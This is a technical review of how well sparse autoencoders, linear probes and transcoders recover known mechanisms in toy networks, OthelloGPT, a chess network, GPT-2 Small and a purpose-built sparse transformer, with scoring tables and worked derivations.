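A network that answers poorly may still contain a reference mechanism. After training with 30% of the labels wrong, Swaroop's networks answered 0.4% of new sums correctly. When Swaroop kept each neuron's main frequency and phases but replaced its weights with ideal waves, accuracy rose to 95.8%. A tool that found periodic features in such a network would be describing its weights correctly.

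### What a sparse autoencoder should find

A permutation either belongs to a coset or doesn't, so a sparse dictionary is better suited to representing coset membership than a position on a circle. The prediction that follows and the figures behind it are derived rather than measured.

Suppose an embedding stores each permutation as its standard 4×4 matrix, in 16 dimensions of equal strength. The matrix is an exact sum of five vectors, one for each place-to-place coset that contains the permutation. The dot product of the embedding with a coset's unit vector is 1 if the permutation belongs to the coset and −0.25 if it does not. This gap, which does not exist for embeddings on a circle, lets a plain ReLU encoder separate members from non-members without error.

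| Dictionary for the S5 embedding | Latents | Active at once | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-to-place cosets | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Positive and negative matrix entries | 32 | up to 16 | more than 4 on average |
| One latent per permutation | 120 | 1 | 2 |

Dictionaries based on cosets, matrix entries or a lookup table can all reconstruct the embedding exactly. The sparsity penalty is lower for cosets than for matrix entries, so training an SAE could select one of these two descriptions, which comparing subspaces cannot do. But the penalty is lower still for a lookup table, as it is for modular addition, so an SAE should find cosets only if it has too few latents for the table.

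The assumption of equal strength may also be wrong. In the table of L and R values, all five cosets for one permutation lie along a single axis, at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. If an embedding contained only that axis, an SAE could not give each of the five cosets its own direction. The S5 embedding that Chughtai and colleagues analysed did use all 16 dimensions, though not necessarily equally.

The prediction is less favourable after the ReLU. Each switch described earlier is active when the product is outside its coset, so 20 of the 25 switches are active on every input. Membership in a coset is marked by an inactive switch, and a method that looks for a few active features is badly suited to finding that.

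No published study appears to have trained an SAE or run circuit discovery on a group-multiplication network and scored the result on cosets. The closest is *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026), which probed networks trained on cyclic, permutation and dihedral groups for the identity, commutativity and subgroups. It detected traces of subgroups, although the training data contained no mention of them. Probing can show that this information is present, but the researcher has to know what to look for. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) offers some discouraging evidence from a different kind of data, which had the symmetries of a square. Ordinary SAEs trained on that data scored well below SAEs with the symmetry built in.

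A direct experiment would take little compute. S6 is a better choice than S5, because a lookup table for it needs 720 latents while the place-to-place cosets need only 36, with six active at once. The researcher would train many networks, use the variance score to identify the cosets that each one uses, and then train SAEs of several designs and widths on the embeddings and on the neurons' activations. Precision and recall should count only those cosets. S6 has 1,455 subgroups, so some latents would match a coset by chance. Training SAEs on randomly initialized networks would show how often that happens.

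An intervention could then test whether the network uses the latents. Suppose b moves the object in place 5 to place 4 and the object in place 1 to place 2. The researcher switches off the latents for these two moves and switches on those for 5 to 2 and 1 to 4. The edited embedding describes another valid permutation, b′, so if the network uses the latents, it should answer ab′ instead of ab.

For circuit discovery, the researcher would choose pairs of inputs that differ in whether the product moves place 5 to place 1, use the method to rank the neurons, and calculate the ranking's AUROC against the neurons known to be used for that coset. If narrow SAEs found the cosets and wide ones built lookup tables, the sparsity penalty would be the cause. If narrow SAEs also missed the cosets, the researcher would next check whether the embeddings give them separate directions.

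## Board states and sentence roles in sequence models

Researchers can also test an SAE on a network whose full algorithm is unknown, if they know a variable the network tracks and can show that the network's answers depend on that variable. They have tested SAEs more directly on two such networks than on the networks that add numbers or multiply permutations. One predicts moves in Othello, and the other is GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, tested on sentences about who gave something to whom.

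### A network that tracks an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) introduced OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It receives only a list of moves, such as D3, E3, without the board or the rules, and predicts which moves are legal next. Its error rate is about 0.01%, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

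The network keeps track of the board. Researchers tested this with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute one weighted sum of an activation for each possible answer and are trained on labelled examples. Probes trained to label squares as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), instead used the labels "mine" for the discs of the player about to move, "yours" for the opponent's, and "empty". These probes were more than 99% accurate from the middle layers onwards. Adding a probe's direction to the activations changed the board they represented, and the predicted moves changed to match, so the network uses this information.

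Researchers only partly understand how OthelloGPT computes the board and then the legal moves, as *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* acknowledges. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used small decision trees to predict neurons' activations from the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons detect that a particular diagonal makes a move legal. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one such pattern at a time. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the pattern, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but other parts of the network must contribute too. Singh and colleagues offer their list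 of neurons as a reference for testing other tools, but the SAE tests below mostly use the board state.

### Nine features out of 180

In 2024, Robert Huben tested whether an SAE would find the board state. He trained an OthelloGPT with the same design as the original on 640,000 games. Its error rate on legal moves was 5%, and linear probes on its sixth layer misclassified 10% of squares.

Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which gives 192 features to find. Huben scored each probe direction by its AUROC for distinguishing boards with the feature from boards without it. Every direction scored above 0.9 except the 12 for the four central squares, which are occupied from the start. That left 180 features known to be readable.

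The SAE had 1,024 latents, twice the number of input dimensions, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. Its encoder and decoder shared weights. After four passes through 100,000 games, it explained 83% of the variance with about 122 latents active at a time. A feature counted as found if a single latent classified it with an AUROC above 0.9.

Only nine features met this standard, and all of them concerned whether a square was empty. This is the easiest property to compute, because a square is empty unless its move has already appeared in the sequence, whereas the colour of a disc depends on every later flip. The best latent for a disc's owner scored 0.86, and it tracked a corner, where discs can never be flipped. Ten SAEs with different random starting weights repeatedly found features near the centre and at the corners.

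Some latents had a clear meaning that was not on the list. One was strongly active when squares F2 to F6 were all white, and weakly active when the five squares next to them were all white.

Huben later gave the encoder and decoder separate weights and tried earlier layers, as others had suggested. The count rose to 33 of 180. Layer 3 was among the best, with up to 30, but only one of these was in the middle ring of squares, between the ring around the centre and the edge.

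### The objections and Huben's answers

The most practical objection was that Huben's network was worse than the original and that he had trained his SAE on too little data, perhaps by a factor of 10 or 100. Huben agreed that the next step was to use the original network. Another group had already trained SAEs on that network, with several widths and penalties, and reported very similar results, so the quality of Huben's network is unlikely to be the main reason for his results. Huben had also found that training collapsed unless the L1 penalty lay in a narrow range. He had accepted 122 active latents because even a perfect dictionary would need 64, one for each square, plus any others.

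Others questioned whether the board state was the right vocabulary. The last layers must determine which moves are legal, so single squares may matter less there than combinations. One researcher training SAEs on the original network had found mostly combinations of neighbouring squares in later layers, and more single squares in the middle ones. Huben agreed that researchers cannot choose a network's vocabulary, but he thought this made the result more interesting. An SAE may find latents that people understand and still miss a vocabulary in the network that people would also understand.

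A more specific objection was that several latents might encode a square together. The L1 penalty favours latents for combinations, as it did for the red circles and green squares described earlier, so an SAE might learn one latent for "A and B" and another for "A and not B" even if the network represents A. If so, groups of latents should classify squares well. Huben called this a plausible failure that someone should test.

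### Scoring latents jointly

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that gives credit for such groups. The team trained more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and as many on a chess network of the same design, which had learned from 16 million human games and made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

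One of their scores, coverage, resembles Huben's test. It takes the best single latent for each square state, measured by F1, and averages over all the states. The other score, board reconstruction, lets latents work together:

1. For each latent, find every square state that is present in at least 95% of the positions where the latent is active. This uses 1,000 games.
2. In 1,000 new games, predict a square state whenever any of its latents is active.
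3. Compare the predicted board with the real one, using F1 and ignoring empty squares.

A latent can therefore miss most of the boards with a given state, as long as other latents cover them. As a theoretical example, suppose the 192 square states have directions at right angles and equal strength, and the three states of each square are equally common and independent of the other squares. One dictionary has one latent for each state. Another divides the board into 32 pairs of squares and has one latent for each of the nine combinations of states in each pair.

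| Dictionary | Latents | Active at once | L1 norm | Best AUROC for a state | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per square state | 192 | 64 | 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One latent per pair of states | 288 | 32 | 45 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The sparsity penalty favours the pairs. Huben's test would find none of the 192 features in that dictionary, although a simple rule could recover the whole board from it. A coverage of 0.50 is also no better than that of a latent that is always active, since each state is present a third of the time.

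The best scores from trained SAEs show a similar pattern:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

When latents are judged jointly, SAEs recover nearly the whole Othello board and most of the chess board. The result of "9 of 180" therefore depended heavily on requiring one latent per feature. The studies also differed in other ways, since Karvonen and colleagues used a better network, four to eight times as many latents and the best of hundreds of SAEs. But even under these conditions, coverage stayed far below reconstruction.

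The Othello coverage may be better than the published 0.52 suggests. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) points out that the code scores only the 128 states for occupied squares but divides by all 192 square states. Othello coverage therefore cannot exceed 0.667. If the 0.52 came from this calculation, the average over the scored states was 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above the limit, so it must have come from a different calculation and is not comparable with the 0.52.

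A latent can score well on board reconstruction without representing the board. Early in a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares. An SAE on the chess network's first layer, where probes find very little about the board, scores 0.52 if these pieces are counted and 0.01 if they aren't, so the published score excludes them. A latent for a common opening could still score well, since it would predict the positions of many pieces at once. The Othello result is more convincing because random Othello games share few such patterns.

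The rule also worked unevenly for concepts beyond the positions of single pieces. The SAEs reached an F1 of 0.92 for whether an en passant capture (a special pawn move) was available, but only 0.20 for whether any piece was pinned, meaning that moving it would expose a more valuable piece to attack. Nobody has shown that the chess network represents pins internally, so the low score may not be a failure of the SAEs.

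Both scores clearly separated trained networks from random ones. The automated interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues tested on language models often did not, which is a good reason to prefer tests with known variables where they exist.

### Later tests on Othello networks

Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on the original OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents. They chose SAEs with a similar L0, between 184 and 260, but board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't reliably show whether an SAE has captured the board. The range reflects training as well as design, because five of the SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues and the other three were trained on rescaled activations.

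Even the sparsest of these SAEs used nearly three latents per square. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports similar density in a smaller Othello network with 128 dimensions, where close to 128 latents were active in the late MLPs. SAEs on language models are much sparser. Every square always has some state, so the board is never a sparse set of facts, which makes Othello a harder test of a sparse method than most text would be.

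Cao and colleagues also tried using the latents to detect illegal moves in a game without labels. Their detector measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and treats unusually small shifts as a sign of an illegal move. It had an AUROC of 0.68 on the raw activations and 0.75 on the latents of a Gated SAE, which computes separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. A linear probe trained on labelled illegal moves reached 0.94.

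Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, judged SAEs more favourably, but by a looser standard. They trained SAEs with ten random seeds, took the 50 best latents from each with an AUROC above 0.7, and mapped the squares they tracked. The maps for layer 1 emphasised corners and edges, and those for layers 2 and 4 showed more of the central squares. They conclude that SAEs separate features better than probes do. However, a map of the best latents doesn't show what share of the board the SAE missed, so it cannot refute the earlier counts. They also found latents that tracked whether a disc was safe from being flipped for the rest of the game. These latents varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead respond to simpler patterns at edges and corners.

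In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) started from the latents and asked how many have a simple description in terms of the game. Zhang trained JumpReLU SAEs on a network for 6×6 Othello and fitted a decision tree to each latent, using hand-written board properties. The share of latents with a nearly perfect description (an F1 above 0.99) fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last. Poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain why the other latents lacked such a description, because replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions barely affected the network's accuracy.

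This decline fits the earlier suggestion that later layers combine squares into more complex conditions. It could also come from gaps in the list of properties. Zhang attributes 13–20% of the learned features to concepts that the list did not cover well, so a latent may score low because no property on the list describes it well.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, questioned the reference list itself. They trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It converts the activation into a matrix B, and scores the claim that square s has state c as

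score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

Lee and colleagues used a probe that has the same three state vectors for all 64 squares. With 52 dimensions for squares and two for states, it was about 99% accurate and had 42% fewer parameters than separate linear probes. One of the two state dimensions separated empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. When they used the probe to edit the board state in the network's activations, the predicted moves changed almost exactly as the rules require.

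The 192 ordinary probe directions can also be reconstructed from these shared parts. The two accounts are therefore consistent about where the information is, but the list of 192 doesn't show how the directions are related. B has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so 104 of the network's 512 dimensions are enough to read the board. The board state alone does not require superposition, just as the circles in the addition network did not. Even an SAE with one perfect latent per square state would not show that "mine on D3" and "mine on E3" are instances of the same state.

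### A dictionary built with labels

An SAE whose features don't match the researcher's concepts may score badly and still be useful. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) presents a test that allows for this. The test uses the Mary-and-John task, in which GPT-2 Small should name the person who receives something from John. Earlier work had identified the attention heads involved, including some that detect the repeated name and others that copy the remaining one.

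Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the repeated name (the subject), the other name (the recipient), and which of them comes first. They then built a dictionary with labels. The vector for "recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences with that recipient, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is then approximately

a ≈ average + v(subject = John) + v(recipient = Mary) + v(order = subject first)

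Subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the one for Anna changed the recipient to Anna. The edit counted as correct if the model predicted the same next word as it did with an activation patched in from a sentence that mentioned Anna. Edits made with the labelled dictionary passed this check in more than 80% of cases for every attribute, at each group of heads tested.

This result gives a realistic upper limit on how well SAEs can do, because it shows that a dictionary with three active vectors can describe and control these activations. If an SAE does much worse, the cause is not how the network stores the information.

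For an SAE, an algorithm compares the latents active on the original sentence with those active on the altered one, and swaps up to a fixed number of them to bring the activation as close as possible to its target. It can choose different latents for each sentence, and they need not mean anything to a person. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the activation each edit removed, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass the test by replacing the entire activation.

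In 2024 they tested SAEs with the standard ReLU design and L1 penalty. Swapping two to six latents in SAEs trained on the task's own sentences could change the order of the names, but changed the recipient only slightly. Edits to the subject were hard to judge because the network's answer was often the same without any edit. SAEs trained on general web text needed many more changes, often 32 or more, and some edits replaced almost the whole activation. These SAEs did about as badly as SAEs trained on the task's sentences whose dictionary vectors were frozen at random values. This test therefore distinguishes learned vectors from random ones more sharply than some of the scores that Korznikov and colleagues examined.

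In the 2025 version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues added newer SAE designs and got better results. With only two latents changed, Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs performed nearly as well as the labelled dictionary, while the standard design remained markedly worse. Choosing latents by how well they matched the attribute being edited worked somewhat less well than letting the algorithm choose freely.

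The successful SAEs learned only from sentences of this one form, and the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, the number that the labelled dictionary uses. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know which sentences to train on or how many latents to allow. Even so, the result shows that SAEs can find a nearly ideal dictionary under good conditions. The poor result for SAEs trained on general text, the kind usually applied to language models, still holds, though only for the standard design.

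### Split and hidden concepts

The names can appear in only two orders, so two latents would be enough to represent the order. At one attention head, the SAEs trained on the task's sentences used ten or more. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with the same name order. These sets barely overlapped, and nothing obvious distinguished one from another. Makelov and colleagues call this over-splitting.

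SAEs trained with other random seeds or on other sentences split the order in similar ways more often than chance would predict, so accidents of the data are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The effect also appeared with artificial activations drawn from two round clouds of points. An SAE with many suitably placed random latents had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud. This held for any strength of the L1 penalty and even with unlimited data, so changing either would not remove the incentive to split. The extra latents probably lower the loss by reconstructing some of the variation within each cloud.

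Over-splitting does less harm to editing than to explanation. The editing algorithm can pick whichever latent is active on a given sentence, but a person searching the dictionary for "the subject comes first" would find only latents that each capture part of it.

The same head also showed the opposite problem, with hardly any latents for one concept. Its activations held both names, and removing either one changed the gap between the two names' logits by about 0.5. But across a wide range of dictionary sizes and penalties, the SAEs found latents for many recipients and few subjects. The labelled vectors for recipients were slightly longer, so Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipients' contribution to the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they shrank it, the more subjects the SAEs found. An SAE can therefore miss most of a variable that affects the network's answer as much as another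 does, because that variable accounts for slightly less of the activation.

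## Transcoders and the recovery of a layer's computation

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation and reconstructs it. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder and the same sparsity penalty, but it is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input x. The error term in its loss is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ = Dz + b is the decoder's output and z is the vector of latent values.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the method because SAE latents on either side of an MLP are hard to connect. The earlier latent affects the later one through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the strength of the connection changes from input to input. A transcoder takes the place of those neurons. If latent i writes the vector dᵢ and latent j in a later layer reads along the vector eⱼ, the direct contribution of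 i to j, before j's ReLU, is

zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only zᵢ, the activation of latent i, depends on the input. If the dot product of latent i's decoder vector and latent j's encoder vector is 0.5, an activation of 3 for latent i always adds 1.5 to latent j's pre-activation. Researchers can therefore read connections from the weights without running the network.

Transcoders have a drawback that researchers were slow to notice, according to *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025). An SAE describes what an activation contains, and a poor choice of dictionary only makes that description awkward. A transcoder, however, stands in for a computation, and it may produce the right outputs by a different method, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. It would then be behaviourally faithful but not mechanistically faithful, and its outputs might differ from the network's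 on unfamiliar inputs.

Olah also gives a reason to expect the difference to stay small. A transcoder has to predict the network's real output after every layer, with only one nonlinear step in between. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same program.

### A latent for one repeated input

To show that a difference can arise even within one layer, Olah chose a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

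yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The reference mechanism has two neurons for each coordinate, and the coordinates don't interact. In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned the reference mechanism almost exactly.

Olah then mixed one fixed input into the data many times, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). When p made up about 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional latent, which contributed

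p · ReLU(s(p·x) − t)

for some scale s and threshold t. With s = 1 and t = 2, for example, the latent has the value 1 at p and stays at zero unless the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. The three latents that should have handled these coordinates had rotated slightly, so that they were no longer active at p. The original layer treats p like any other input, so only the transcoder had memorised it.

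The sparsity penalty explains why a transcoder can favour memorising p. The true mechanism needs three active latents at p, and the memorised version needs one. If p makes up a share r of the data and each active latent adds λ to the loss, memorising p lowers the average sparsity penalty by 2rλ per input, or 0.1λ when r is 5%. The memorised version has the lower total loss when this reduction exceeds the average increase in loss from its errors on other inputs. The calculation fits Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controlled whether such latents appeared.

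A small change to the input reveals the problem, which the reconstruction error at p does not. If the first coordinate rises from 1 to 1.1, the original layer raises only its first output to 1.1, while the latent in the example rises to 1.1 and raises all three outputs. The Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which each output changes with each input, shows this difference. For the first three coordinates at p, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the latent's is all ones.

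Olah therefore added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive for a large model, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average:

‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖² = E‖J_layer·v − J_transcoder·v‖²

where the components of the random vector v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With this penalty, the memorising latent disappeared, although the three ordinary latents remained slightly rotated.

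A transcoder can partly evade the penalty by learning latents with large weights and very negative offsets. These latents are barely active, so they add little to the loss, but they have steep gradients. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the feature and nine small by-products that a good description should leave out. Olah presents all of this as a preliminary note with low confidence. Language models memorise some repeated text, so a transcoder latent for one passage isn't necessarily a mistake.

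### Two steps replaced by one

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen the constraint that Olah relied on. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a CLT whose latents each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ z₁ + D₂→ℓ z₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ zℓ

Neighbouring layers often strengthen the same feature, and separate transcoders would represent it once per layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent it just once, which makes circuits much smaller. When the largest CLT for an 18-layer language model replaced all of the model's MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

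The output of a late layer no longer has to come from what the previous layer produced. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests the consequences on a handmade network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, and each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

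g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is +1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. Therefore e + f gives the first XOR, g + h gives the second, and i is 1 only when both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the network's activations, so superposition does not complicate the test.

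The researchers trained a CLT with 32 latents per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight latents, all in the first layer. Four of them corresponded to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. Deleting the second-layer neuron in the real network destroys the answer, but the CLT's circuit shows no computation in that layer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept both steps of the computation.

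One step is enough because there are only 16 possible inputs. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are +1 and b and d are −1, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. A latent with this formula can write 1 to e, g and i at once. Twelve latents of this kind, one for each input with at least one true XOR, would reproduce the whole network. The table compares the real mechanism with this lookup table, which is a derived example and not the CLT that the researchers trained.

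| Inputs | How many | Active neurons, layer 1 | Active neurons, layer 2 | Active latents, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither true | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The real mechanism averages 1.25 active units per input, and the lookup table averages 0.75. Separate transcoders could also use a lookup table in the first layer, but they would still need a latent for i in the second. The trained CLT had about two active latents per input. If its decoder could add constant offsets, as the lookup table requires, the CLT was less sparse than either solution. This one example is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of sparsity than the form of the penalty is.

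That penalty, in the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, is

λ · Σ tanh(k · ‖Dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

where k is a constant and ‖Dᵢ‖ is the length of all of latent i's decoder vectors joined end to end. Suppose that writing to one layer gives the tanh an argument of 1, so the cost is 0.76. Writing an equally long vector to a second layer multiplies the length by √2 and raises the cost to 0.89, whereas a second latent would bring it to 1.52. With all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, one latent costs 1.00 and twelve separate latents cost 9.14. In a TopK CLT, additional decoders are completely free. Once a latent is active in an early layer, it is therefore cheaper to extend it to later layers than to activate new latents there.

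### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

The evidence from real language models is indirect. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, with otherwise matching setups. The per-layer transcoders had a similar number of active latents in every layer, but the CLT often had more than three times as many in the first layer as in later ones. This is what one would expect if the CLT's early latents were replacing computation that the model does in later layers.

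When per-layer transcoders were applied to Gemma-2-2B on several dozen prompts, their latents' contributions to the model's top prediction built up steadily through the layers, whereas with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) almost all the contributions came from the first two layers. This comparison is less well controlled because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma continues a widely copied software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders' explanation was general grammar with a memorised correction. They included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against these latents changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The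 CLT had no such latents, and its circuit connected the words of the licence almost directly to the answer, so its explanation was pure memorisation. The steering results support the per-layer explanation, but without a reference mechanism, the per-layer transcoders may have introduced a step that the model doesn't use.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) adds preliminary evidence from two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Latents that sent more of their output to later layers tended to bear less resemblance to any neuron in the layer they read from, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the shortcut account, but the same pattern would appear if those latents correctly combined the work of several layers.

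An intervention can distinguish these possibilities. Cutting the connection between the layers should leave most of the behaviour intact if they strengthen the same feature independently, but destroy it if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed. Changing training to add up the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors separately might also help, because it would remove the √N discount. However, one researcher who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how L0 was spread across layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, which would block the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

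Some researchers reply that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. If a CLT matched the network on every input, it would be hard to say what harm the missing step did. In the XOR example, though, the network and the lookup table can give different answers outside the original 16 inputs. For a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 2 and then i = 1. In the lookup table, every latent that writes to i is zero, so the table gives 0.

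Agreement on new inputs would still not show which mechanism the network uses. A program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses long multiplication give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Either could be used to predict the other's output, but finding out whether a model works through intermediate steps, or where to intervene in it, requires knowing the actual mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test mechanistic faithfulness by changing a latent's direction in the real model and checking whether other latents and the output respond as the circuit predicts. The responses generally matched the predictions, with some deviations.

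### A language model with known neurons

Both toy models are tiny. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a larger test by training a language model whose own MLPs are sparse. It has five layers and 256-dimensional activations, and learned from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active for each token:

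MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

Each neuron has an input vector, which determines when it is active, and an output vector, which it then adds to the layer's output. These known vectors are the reference. The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The transcoder predicted the layer's output from the layer's input, while the SAE reconstructed the output from the output itself.

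The transcoder left about 1% of the output unexplained and the SAE about 4%. The mean-max cosine similarity to the true output vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder did better than the SAE in every variant, including those where the transcoder's selection rule differed from the network's.

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder, output vectors | SAE, output vectors | Transcoder, input vectors |
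|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The SAE fails even though the data satisfy its assumptions exactly. Every output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list, with no negative coefficients, and the SAE has the right number of latents. But it has to infer which neurons were active from a sum in which their contributions overlap. The transcoder receives the layer's input, where the correct input vectors would identify the active neurons without error. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to the stricter task of reproducing a function, since an SAE can reach a low error with vectors unrelated to the layer's mechanism.

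The transcoder's own similarity scores are also less impressive than its reconstruction. The average of 0.709 for output vectors corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees and the 0.564 for input vectors to 56 degrees, while random vectors would reach roughly 0.24. The 0.709 would also result if the transcoder had found 62% of the output vectors exactly and matched the rest no better than chance. As with the artificial data, rarely active neurons are likely candidates for the missing vectors. About 3.5% of the model's neurons are almost never active, so no method could learn them from data. Even so, the transcoder had the same form as the layer and could have copied it perfectly, but it explained 99% of the output with a substantially different set of vectors.

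### How good a reference neurons are

The Sparse Transformer's neurons are a strong reference for what the layer computes, because the layer's output is exactly the sum of their contributions. Korznikov and colleagues separately tested, in two ways, whether these neurons are also the right units for people to understand. In an automated interpretability test like the one described earlier, a language model's descriptions of 100 neurons predicted their activity correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model of equal quality and 50% for guessing.

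They also looked for small groups of neurons that could produce a given prediction alone. For 15 of 16 prompts, at most 49 neurons were enough to reach 95% of the original probability, with a median of 12. But these small circuits were not always complete. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", yet removing them still left 90% of the original probability, so other neurons evidently support the same answer. If several neurons share one concept, a transcoder that merges them would score lower, even though people might prefer its description.

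An ordinary model's neurons are a weaker reference. Korznikov and colleagues trained a standard MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. It explained about 92% of the layer's output, but each of its neurons drew mostly on about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One MLP neuron combined neurons for body parts, for verbs after "they", for "again" and for expressions of time.

Shabalin and Piotrowski nevertheless found that neurons account for much of what transcoders recover from ordinary models. They compared 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the neurons of the layers they approximate. In later layers, around half of all latent activations came from latents whose input and output vectors both closely matched those of a single neuron. In a layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The latents that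 matched neurons alone gave the same similarity, while all the others together gave only 0.05.

The other latents were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the latents that appeared in both. With 32,000 latents, 78% of the shared ones matched neurons. With a million latents, the share fell to 48%, so larger transcoders find some repeatable structure beyond single neurons. But the million-latent transcoders shared only about 22,000 latents, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons if positive and negative activations count separately.

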